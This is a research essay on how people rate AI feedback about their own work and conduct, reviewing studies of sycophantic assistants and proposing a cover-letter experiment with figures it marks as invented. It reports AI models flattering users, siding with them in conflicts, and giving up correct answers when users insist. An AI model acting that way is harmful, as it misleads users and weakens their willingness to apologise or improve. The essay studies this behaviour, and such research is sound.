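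Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because the users' reactions were positive, a decision it later called wrong. This doesn't clearly show that outsiders can see through flattery that users enjoy, because the testers weren't quite outsiders. They also held their own conversations with the model, though they knew what OpenAI wanted from it and probably had less at stake in the answers. User feedback was also among the signals OpenAI had been watching when it decided over the weekend that something was wrong.

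OpenAI's account is the best public evidence that first-person ratings can push a widely used assistant towards sycophancy. But OpenAI called it an early assessment, published no figures, and had made several changes at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. It also didn't say what share of questions were personal, but it said people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier.

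### What strangers miss

No study yet appears to have had the same AI answer rated both by the person it is about and by a stranger. Comparing existing collections can't show whether the difference matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that raters' preference for agreement differs between their three collections partly because the raters had different roles, but all the raters judged answers to their own prompts, so first-person versus third-person rating can't be the reason. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that votes from arena websites, unlike PRISM's ratings, show no preference for polite answers, although both are also first-person. Topics and recruitment evidently matter a great deal.

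Anthropic researchers in Bai and colleagues' study judged about 320 pairs of answers that crowdworkers had already judged. They agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, when chance agreement would be 50%. This was close to the right comparison, though unintentionally, because the workers were judging their own conversations and the researchers were judging other people's. But the two groups also differed in expertise, the sample probably included conversations in which workers were trying to provoke harmful answers, and nobody sorted the pairs by whether the prompt was about the worker.

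*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions people said they had expressed in their own posts with the emotions strangers saw in them. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even annotators from the writer's own group identified on average only 29% of the emotions the writer reported. If strangers read people this poorly, an annotator may not notice that a question about a cover letter is really a request for reassurance. His ratings would then be less sycophantic, but he would also be a poor judge of whether a reply was kind enough.

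### Other reasons for a gap

If authors did rate praise of their letters higher than strangers did, the self-motives would be only one possible explanation. Another is that the woman knows more about her own case. Suppose the assistant tells her that she exaggerates her part in a project she led. She knows the criticism is wrong and the stranger doesn't, so she can rightly rate it lower without any wish to feel good. Her knowledge can also lead her to rate praise lower, for instance if she knows that a friend wrote the admired paragraph.

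She also bears the consequences. A stranger loses nothing by rewarding a pleasant reply, but she may lose the job if the reply misses a serious fault in her letter, so she has more reason than he does to value criticism. The effect of these consequences on her ratings could therefore be mistaken for a self-motive, or could just as easily hide one. She should be most open to criticism before she sends the letter. Once she has sent it, criticism can't help with this application, and she may be more inclined to protect her self-image.

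### An experiment that would measure the difference

An experiment could recruit people who are about to send a real application and ask each of them how good their cover letter is. An AI assistant would then write a favourable and an unfavourable assessment of every letter, equally long, specific and polite. The applicant and a stranger would each rate both assessments. The table uses invented figures to show how much higher the favourable assessment might score than the unfavourable one, assuming that confident people write somewhat better letters.

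| Motive at work in authors | Confident authors | Strangers, same letters | Doubtful authors | Strangers, same letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-motive | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-enhancement | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Self-verification | 4 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The experiment needs strangers as raters because confident authors may deserve more praise. It would also need two more groups of strangers to test the other explanations. One would read the author's notes on her career before rating, and the other would earn a bonus if the letter won an interview. If the gap between author and stranger closed in the first group, the author's extra knowledge would explain it, and if it closed in the second, her stake in the outcome would.

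The last row of the table is ambiguous in another way, because a confident author who wants only the truth also has reason to doubt a critic. The experimenters could address this by having recruiters mark each letter and showing everyone the mark before they rate the assessments. An author who still preferred the assessment that the recruiters had contradicted would probably do so because she wanted to hear it, unless she thought the recruiters were wrong too.

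If authors chose the favourable assessment 60% of the time and strangers 50%, the study would need nearly 400 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more to compare confident authors with unsure ones.

A cheaper study could use existing comparisons from HH-RLHF or Community Alignment in which users discussed their own work. Researchers could ask strangers to compare the same answers and see whether the original raters had favoured praise more than the strangers did. They wouldn't know what the original raters had thought of their work beforehand, so they could detect a gap but couldn't tell self-enhancement from self-verification.

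## How do people rate AI feedback on their own work and conduct?

Researchers have asked people to rate AI feedback on a quarrel they had, a piece of their writing or the way they talk to colleagues. People usually rated favourable feedback higher, though often by a modest margin. It is harder to tell whether they wanted to think well of themselves or to have their existing view of themselves confirmed.

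### Quarrels, real and imagined

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, preprint October 2025, published in *Science* the following year) reports two experiments on AI feedback about people's conduct. The figures here are from the preprint. In the first experiment, 804 people each read one of four posts from an internet forum where writers describe a dispute and readers decide who was in the wrong. The forum's readers had blamed the writer in all four posts, but GPT-4o had not. Participants imagined that they were the writer, then read an AI reply that sided with either the writer or the forum's readers.

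In the second, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own, such as one over leaving somebody out or interfering in someone else's business, and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the model to treat some participants' actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and others' as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

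The table shows the percentage by which average answers were higher or lower among people whose AI took their side than among the others.

| What people rated | Imagined conflict | Their own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the AI's replies | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morality | +6% | +9% |
| Willingness to use it again | +13% | +13% |
| How right they thought their behaviour had been | +62% | +25% |
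| Willingness to apologise, put things right or change | −28% | −10% |

In the live experiment, one system defended whatever the user had done and the other condemned it, yet users rated the quality of their replies only about half a point apart on a seven-point scale. People evidently found something of value in the critical replies, which were presumably just as fluent and which mentioned the other person and their point of view more often.

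Self-enhancement would explain why people preferred the system that took their side, but so would self-verification if they already thought they had behaved well. The study did not ask them about this beforehand. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous situations, so some participants may have had no firm opinion to confirm. Others may have behaved reasonably and had good grounds for giving the critical system a low rating, because it condemned everyone in its group.

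Comparing the imagined conflict with the real ones gives a rough check on how much people's self-regard mattered. If participants favoured the agreeable system because it defended their own conduct, its lead should have been larger when the conduct was theirs. Its lead in quality was 9% in both experiments. This is only weak evidence against the self-motives, because participants in the first experiment were trying to feel what the writer would feel, and because they read one reply rather than arguing for eight rounds.

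People who wanted an honest opinion may also have rated the flattering system highly. Participants described it as "objective" and "fair", and such descriptions were about equally common in the two groups. A user who wants the truth can mistake flattery for it and rate it highly, so her rating is a poor guide to what she wanted.

Cheng and colleagues also found no reliable differences in the effects by people's age, gender, personality or attitudes to AI. They did not measure what participants thought of themselves.

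### When the comparison is a neutral assistant

Cheng's participants received AI feedback that either defended or accused them, so their ratings can't separate how much they liked agreement from how much they disliked blame. Lujain Ibrahim and seven colleagues, including Cheng, used a neutral assistant as their main comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They made it neutral by using a second call to the model to remove validating language from each reply.

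Their longest experiment was a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Each person used a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations on topics they picked from a list of 16. The researchers based the topics on possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, because uncritical support for these could do some harm.

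People with the sycophantic assistant felt more understood than people with either of the other assistants. They also found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to follow the advice. The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, although the assistant kept no memory of earlier conversations.

The trial also tested whether three weeks of support would inflate people's opinions of themselves. The researchers measured differences with Cohen's d, the gap between two groups in standard deviations (0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large). Compared with users of the neutral assistant, users of the sycophantic one did not rate themselves reliably higher relative to the average person (d = 0.06). They rated themselves slightly higher relative to specific people they knew, but the difference was not statistically significant (d = 0.11). Their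 intellectual humility was about the same (d = 0.01).

The published figures for the first comparison are compatible with anything from a very slight fall to a positive effect of about 0.17, so they rule out a large inflation but not a small one. This makes the null result informative, because the participants were flattered a dozen times and clearly enjoyed it.

There are several possible explanations for why people enjoyed the assistant's agreement but didn't change their views of themselves. Shrauger's distinction between feelings and thoughts would predict this, since people can enjoy praise without believing it. Self-verification would predict it too, because an assistant that confirms what people already think gives them no reason to change their minds. Agreement about one doubtful decision may also be too narrow to change how a person compares herself with everyone else. The trial's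 results don't show which explanation is right.

In another of their experiments, 391 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral assistant and then rated the kinds of support it had given. The sycophantic assistant scored much higher for esteem support, meaning that it recognised their strengths (d = 0.73), but no higher for practical advice and new perspectives (d = 0.07). So people could distinguish feeling valued from getting advice when they were asked about each separately. When people in the three-week trial were asked whether their conversations had been helpful, the sycophantic assistant scored higher. Ratings of helpfulness probably reflect some of the pleasure of the conversation as well as the advice, which matters because developers often ask raters about helpfulness.

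The neutral comparison also casts some doubt on how to interpret Cheng's finding about repairing conflicts. In a further experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral assistant. Blame is not the same as willingness to apologise, but part of the gap in the earlier experiments may have come from the accusing system making people more contrite, rather than from the agreeable one making them less so.

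When people could choose which of the three kinds of assistant to continue with, some chose the challenging one. They were more likely than those who chose the sycophantic one to say that it had given the most objective advice. Of the people in this research, they are the most likely to have been guided by self-assessment, although a person who doubts herself might also call an assistant objective because its criticism matches her own doubts.

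### Can an assistant agree too much?

Studies that compare only two or three kinds of assistant can't show whether approval keeps rising as flattery gets stronger. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, compared replies at five levels of validation. Critical replies challenged the user's perspective, and neutral replies took no side. Affirmative replies gave limited, polite support, sycophantic replies praised the user and took their side, and hyper-sycophantic replies glorified them. In one questionnaire, 501 people judged replies about personal conflicts, and in another, 502 judged replies about conflicts at work.

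Participants trusted the assistant more and rated it as more competent when its replies were neutral or affirmative than when they were critical, but both ratings fell as the replies became sycophantic. Perceived warmth peaked at the affirmative level and mostly fell after that, except in personal conflicts about relationships, where the most extravagant replies seemed warmer again. Participants rated the replies as more sycophantic at each successive level, with an especially large jump between the affirmative and the sycophantic replies.

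Trust fell when the praise became stronger, which should not have happened if people simply wanted to hear good things about themselves. Self-assessment would explain the fall, because people learn nothing about themselves from an assistant that praises everyone. Self-verification could also explain it, if the praise went beyond what people thought they deserved.

However, these participants were judging replies to written scenarios, not to their own problems, so neither motive had much chance to affect their ratings. The questions asked whether a reply matched "my point of view", but that view belonged to a character. An onlooker may see through flattery that the person being flattered would enjoy.

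This may be why the results differ from those of the three-week trial, in which people preferred the sycophantic assistant to the neutral one. It could also matter that each participant in the trial used only one assistant, while Yu and Rau's participants read a series of replies and could compare them. Another possible reason is that the strongest replies in the questionnaire were more lavish than support for a user's views usually is. The trial's assistant may have been closer to the affirmative level, which Yu and Rau's participants also liked.

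Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four levels of sycophancy in live conversation, using one OpenAI model under different instructions. The "objective" assistant was told to put accuracy first and point out flawed reasoning. The default assistant had no special instructions. The mildly sycophantic assistant affirmed users before raising any concern, and the strongly sycophantic one never told them they were wrong. Two hundred people each discussed three policy questions with one of these assistants: whether social media companies should moderate content more strongly, whether a four-day week should become standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics.

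In this experiment, people rated the objective assistant lowest. It averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic assistant. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default assistant. But neither sycophantic assistant scored reliably higher than the default one on any of these measures.

Naveed and Fain point out that the default assistant was already very agreeable. On standard test questions in which a user states an opinion, it gave the answer matching that opinion 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. Ordinary training may therefore have already produced most of the approval that comes from agreeing with users.

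When simulated users kept insisting on a wrong answer, the objective assistant ended up right on 82% of the questions, the default assistant on 60% and the strongly sycophantic one on 9%. This doesn't show that people preferred inaccurate answers, because the ratings came from a different task. In that task, participants discussed matters of opinion, where there was no reason to expect the objective assistant to be more accurate.

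The experiment also doesn't show that people disliked disagreement itself. The objective assistant also had instructions to be brief, skip unnecessary praise and mention flaws "even when not asked", and Naveed and Fain concede that they can't separate the effect of what it said from the effect of how it said it. For most people, a view on plastic bags is not part of how they see themselves, so the ratings are better evidence of a wish to have one's opinions supported than of a wish to have one's self-view confirmed.

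### Comments on people's writing

Naveed and Fain also tested the four assistants as editors, with 198 different people. Each person wrote two emails without help, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They revised each email after at least two rounds of comments from the assistant, which was not allowed to rewrite it. Another AI model graded every draft from 0 to 5. It was not told which assistant the writer had used, or whether the draft was the first or the last.

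| Assistant | Average gain in grade | Average words added |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 0.337 | 14.7 |
| Default | 0.285 | 8.9 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 0.316 | 6.7 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 0.239 | 8.8 |

The emails improved a little in every group, and final grades did not differ detectably between groups after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first drafts. People who worked with the objective assistant added more words than those who worked with the mildly sycophantic one, but the extra words brought no measurable benefit.

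Honest editing may still be better than flattery. The margin of error for the objective assistant's advantage over the default one runs from −0.13 to 0.18, and the average gain was only 0.30, so a worthwhile difference could easily have gone undetected. All four assistants, including the most sycophantic, also had instructions to identify problems with clarity, grammar and tone, which probably made them more alike. Nearly two-thirds of the participants described their English as advanced and may have had little to learn about writing to a shop. Nobody revised an email without comments, so some of the gain may have come from rereading the draft.

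Naveed and Fain also did not ask the writers to rate the comments, which would have been the most relevant measurement here. The ratings of respect and trust come from the people who discussed policy, so we don't know whether writers would have given lower ratings to the editor who made them do more work.

One of the paper's automated tests is more relevant to self-verification. Each assistant commented on poems, arguments and mathematical work, with and without a remark from the user about the piece, and GPT-4o judged which comments were more positive. When the user said she really liked the piece, the default assistant was more positive in 95% of the pairs that differed. When she said she really disliked it, the assistant was less positive in 98% of them. Even the objective assistant was less positive 93% of the time when the user disliked the piece.

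An assistant that behaves this way will probably agree with a doubtful writer as readily as with a proud one, as we would expect if training had rewarded confirmation as well as praise. But saying you dislike a poem isn't the same as admitting you wrote a bad one. Also, no human rated these comments, so the test shows how the assistants behaved but not what their users wanted.

### A kind word after a harsh review

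In *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary*, Yang, Uhde and colleagues (2025) asked 137 people to write a 250-word cover letter for a job creating social media content. Several days later, each person received a critique of their letter, which the researchers had told GPT-4 to write in a harsh tone. In one critique, GPT-4 told an applicant with two degrees in biology that the attempt to connect them with organisational skills was "weak and unpersuasive".

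The researchers varied two things at random. Half of the participants read that their letter scored 4 out of 5 among all the candidates, and half that it scored 2, regardless of its quality. About half also received a short positive summary after the critique, in which GPT-4 presented the same points as opportunities. The summary for the applicant with the biology degrees called the letter "a promising foundation". Everyone then revised their letter. The table compares participants who received the summary with those who did not.

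| Measure (possible range) | Critique alone | Critique and positive summary |
|---|---|---|
| How positive the feedback felt (1–7) | 3.92 | 4.74 |
| Fairness of the feedback (1–7) | 5.45 | 6.17 |
| Fairness of the reviewer (1–7) | 5.15 | 5.80 |
| Feeling of competence while revising (1–7) | 4.39 | 5.02 |
| Own view of the revision's quality and the effort put in (1–7) | 5.15 | 5.62 |
| Quality of the revision, according to two outside raters (4–20) | 13.1 | 13.3 |

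The summary made people feel better and think more highly of the reviewer and of their own revisions. Raters who did not know the purpose of the research noticed no improvement in the revisions themselves. If people had rated this feedback by how well it had worked, they would have misjudged the summary's effect.

Yang and colleagues report that the summary made the feedback seem fairer but not more useful. Their usefulness questions asked whether the feedback had influenced the revision and whether people had applied it. The question about whether it offered helpful suggestions belonged to the fairness scale, which rose. So people who received the summary used the critique about as much as the others did, but rated it more highly. This doesn't show that they judged the review's value separately from its pleasantness. It agrees with Anseel and Lievens, who found that people consider favourable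 feedback more useful.

Self-enhancement is the simplest explanation for these ratings. But along with its praise, the summary repeated some of the advice in a form that may have been easier to follow, so a person who wanted only to improve could also have preferred to have it.

The score had a different effect. A low score made people feel worse than a high one (3.81 against 4.93 out of 7), but also led them to rewrite more of the letter. People with low scores may have wanted to do better, or people who got 4 out of 5 may have thought their letter needed less work. As with the summary, the raters found no reliable difference in the quality of the rewritten letters.

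This experiment is weaker evidence about AI than its title suggests, because most participants probably thought a person had written the critiques. The researchers did not reveal the author, and only a minority guessed ChatGPT.

### A profile of how you talk

All of these experiments gave people feedback on something they had done or written. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, Shang and colleagues (2026) instead gave people feedback on what they were like. Twenty employees of one large organisation first rated their own behaviour at work on 92 statements from a standard communication questionnaire, such as "I like to talk a lot". An AI system then read their meeting transcripts and chat messages from the previous 90 days and rated the employees on the same statements. The employees compared the two sets of ratings trait by trait and could read the conversations the AI had based its ratings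 on.

The researchers sorted 411 of these comparisons by what the employee decided.

| Decision | Number |
|---|---|
| The AI's rating and the self-rating agreed | 141 |
| The employee defended the self-rating | 142 |
| The employee settled on something in between | 42 |
| The employee adopted the AI's rating | 31 |
| No clear decision | 55 |

When the ratings disagreed and the employee reached a decision, the employee defended the self-rating about two-thirds of the time and moved at least partway towards the AI's rating the rest of the time. These figures are approximate because the researchers say some cases were borderline, and elsewhere in the paper they put the number of compromises at 99.

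Self-verification theory predicts that people will defend their self-views, but these employees often had good reasons to defend theirs. The AI had taken sarcasm literally and had treated leading a meeting as a sign of a dominant personality when it was part of the job. It also had no access to unrecorded conversations. A person who wanted only an accurate profile would have rejected such ratings too.

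The AI's errors were mostly flattering, so when employees accepted a correction, it was often a compliment. On a five-point scale, the AI rated employees on average 1.69 points higher than they rated themselves on preciseness and about a point higher on expressiveness. It rated them lower on verbal aggressiveness and on manipulating the impression they make. After seeing examples of their own well-organised messages, one employee concluded, "maybe I'm just a little harsh on myself". Another had not thought of themselves as someone who made people laugh until the AI showed them evidence.

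Self-enhancement could explain why these people changed their minds, but so could the evidence, which was unusually good. It was a transcript of their own words, which may be at least as hard to dismiss as the psychologist in Szumowska's studies.

Some employees also accepted unflattering corrections. One agreed with the AI that their messages showed more worry than they would have liked. Another, who had given themselves the lowest rating for ingratiating behaviour, raised it by a point or two after reading examples of their compliments to colleagues, but stayed below the AI's rating of 4.

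Shang and colleagues do not say how many of the accepted corrections were flattering, a count that would provide a simple test of people's motives. If people adopted favourable corrections much more readily than unfavourable ones with equally good evidence, that would indicate self-enhancement. If they resisted both equally, that would point towards self-verification, or towards ordinary caution about a fallible judge. The result would still be tentative, because the study had only 31 adopted ratings from 20 people, who were explaining their decisions aloud to a researcher.

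The employees also judged messages that an AI had written on their behalf, without knowing what information it had used. They ranked the message based on the AI's profile of them first 42.5% of the time, the message that used no personal information 32.5% of the time, and the message based on their self-ratings 25% of the time. If they had wanted an assistant to reflect their view of themselves, they might have been expected to prefer the message based on their self-ratings. But the messages based on the AI's profile also drew on excerpts from their real conversations, so those messages may simply have sounded more like them.

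### What people thought of themselves beforehand

Several of these experiments recorded people's self-views beforehand, which is needed to test self-enhancement against self-verification. But none compared how people with positive and negative self-views rated positive and negative feedback.

| Experiment | Self-view recorded first | What the researchers did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, conflicts | None | |
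| Ibrahim and colleagues, three-week trial | How people compared themselves with others | Adjusted the final scores for it |
| Yu and Rau, five levels of validation | None | |
| Naveed and Fain, emails | How good people thought their English writing was | Described the sample |
| Yang and colleagues, cover letters | How confident people were of writing a cover letter | Measured how far it fell |
| Shang and colleagues, communication profiles | Self-ratings on 92 statements | Compared them with the AI's ratings |

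The experiment on cover letters comes closest to such a test. Participants answered nine questions about their confidence in the relevant skill days before they received feedback on it. The researchers assigned scores of 4 or 2 at random, so the score did not depend on the quality of the letter. If everybody wants to feel good, both confident people and people who doubt their letters should judge the feedback fairer when it comes with a 4, but if people want confirmation, those who doubt their letters should judge it fairer with a 2.

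Yang and colleagues report that the score affected people's feelings, but they report no such effect on how fair the feedback seemed. The average effect would be near zero if the score made no difference to anyone, but also if confident and doubtful people reacted in opposite ways. Splitting the participants by their initial confidence would show which happened. With 137 people, this analysis would usually detect an interaction of .30, Kwang and Swann's average for self-verification in studies of belief, but it could easily miss an interaction half that size. The result would also be less clear because every score came with a harsh critique, so even people who got a 4 read a long list of faults.

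The three-week trial has many more participants and its data are public, so anyone could check whether people who began with a low opinion of themselves were less pleased with the sycophantic assistant than the rest. But how people compare themselves with the average person may have little to do with whether they think they were right to end a friendship, so finding no difference would be only weak evidence against self-verification.

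The email experiment would need new data because the writers never rated their assistants. A repeat would only have to ask for those ratings and recruit more people who doubt their writing, since fewer than one in five of the original participants rated their English below upper-intermediate.
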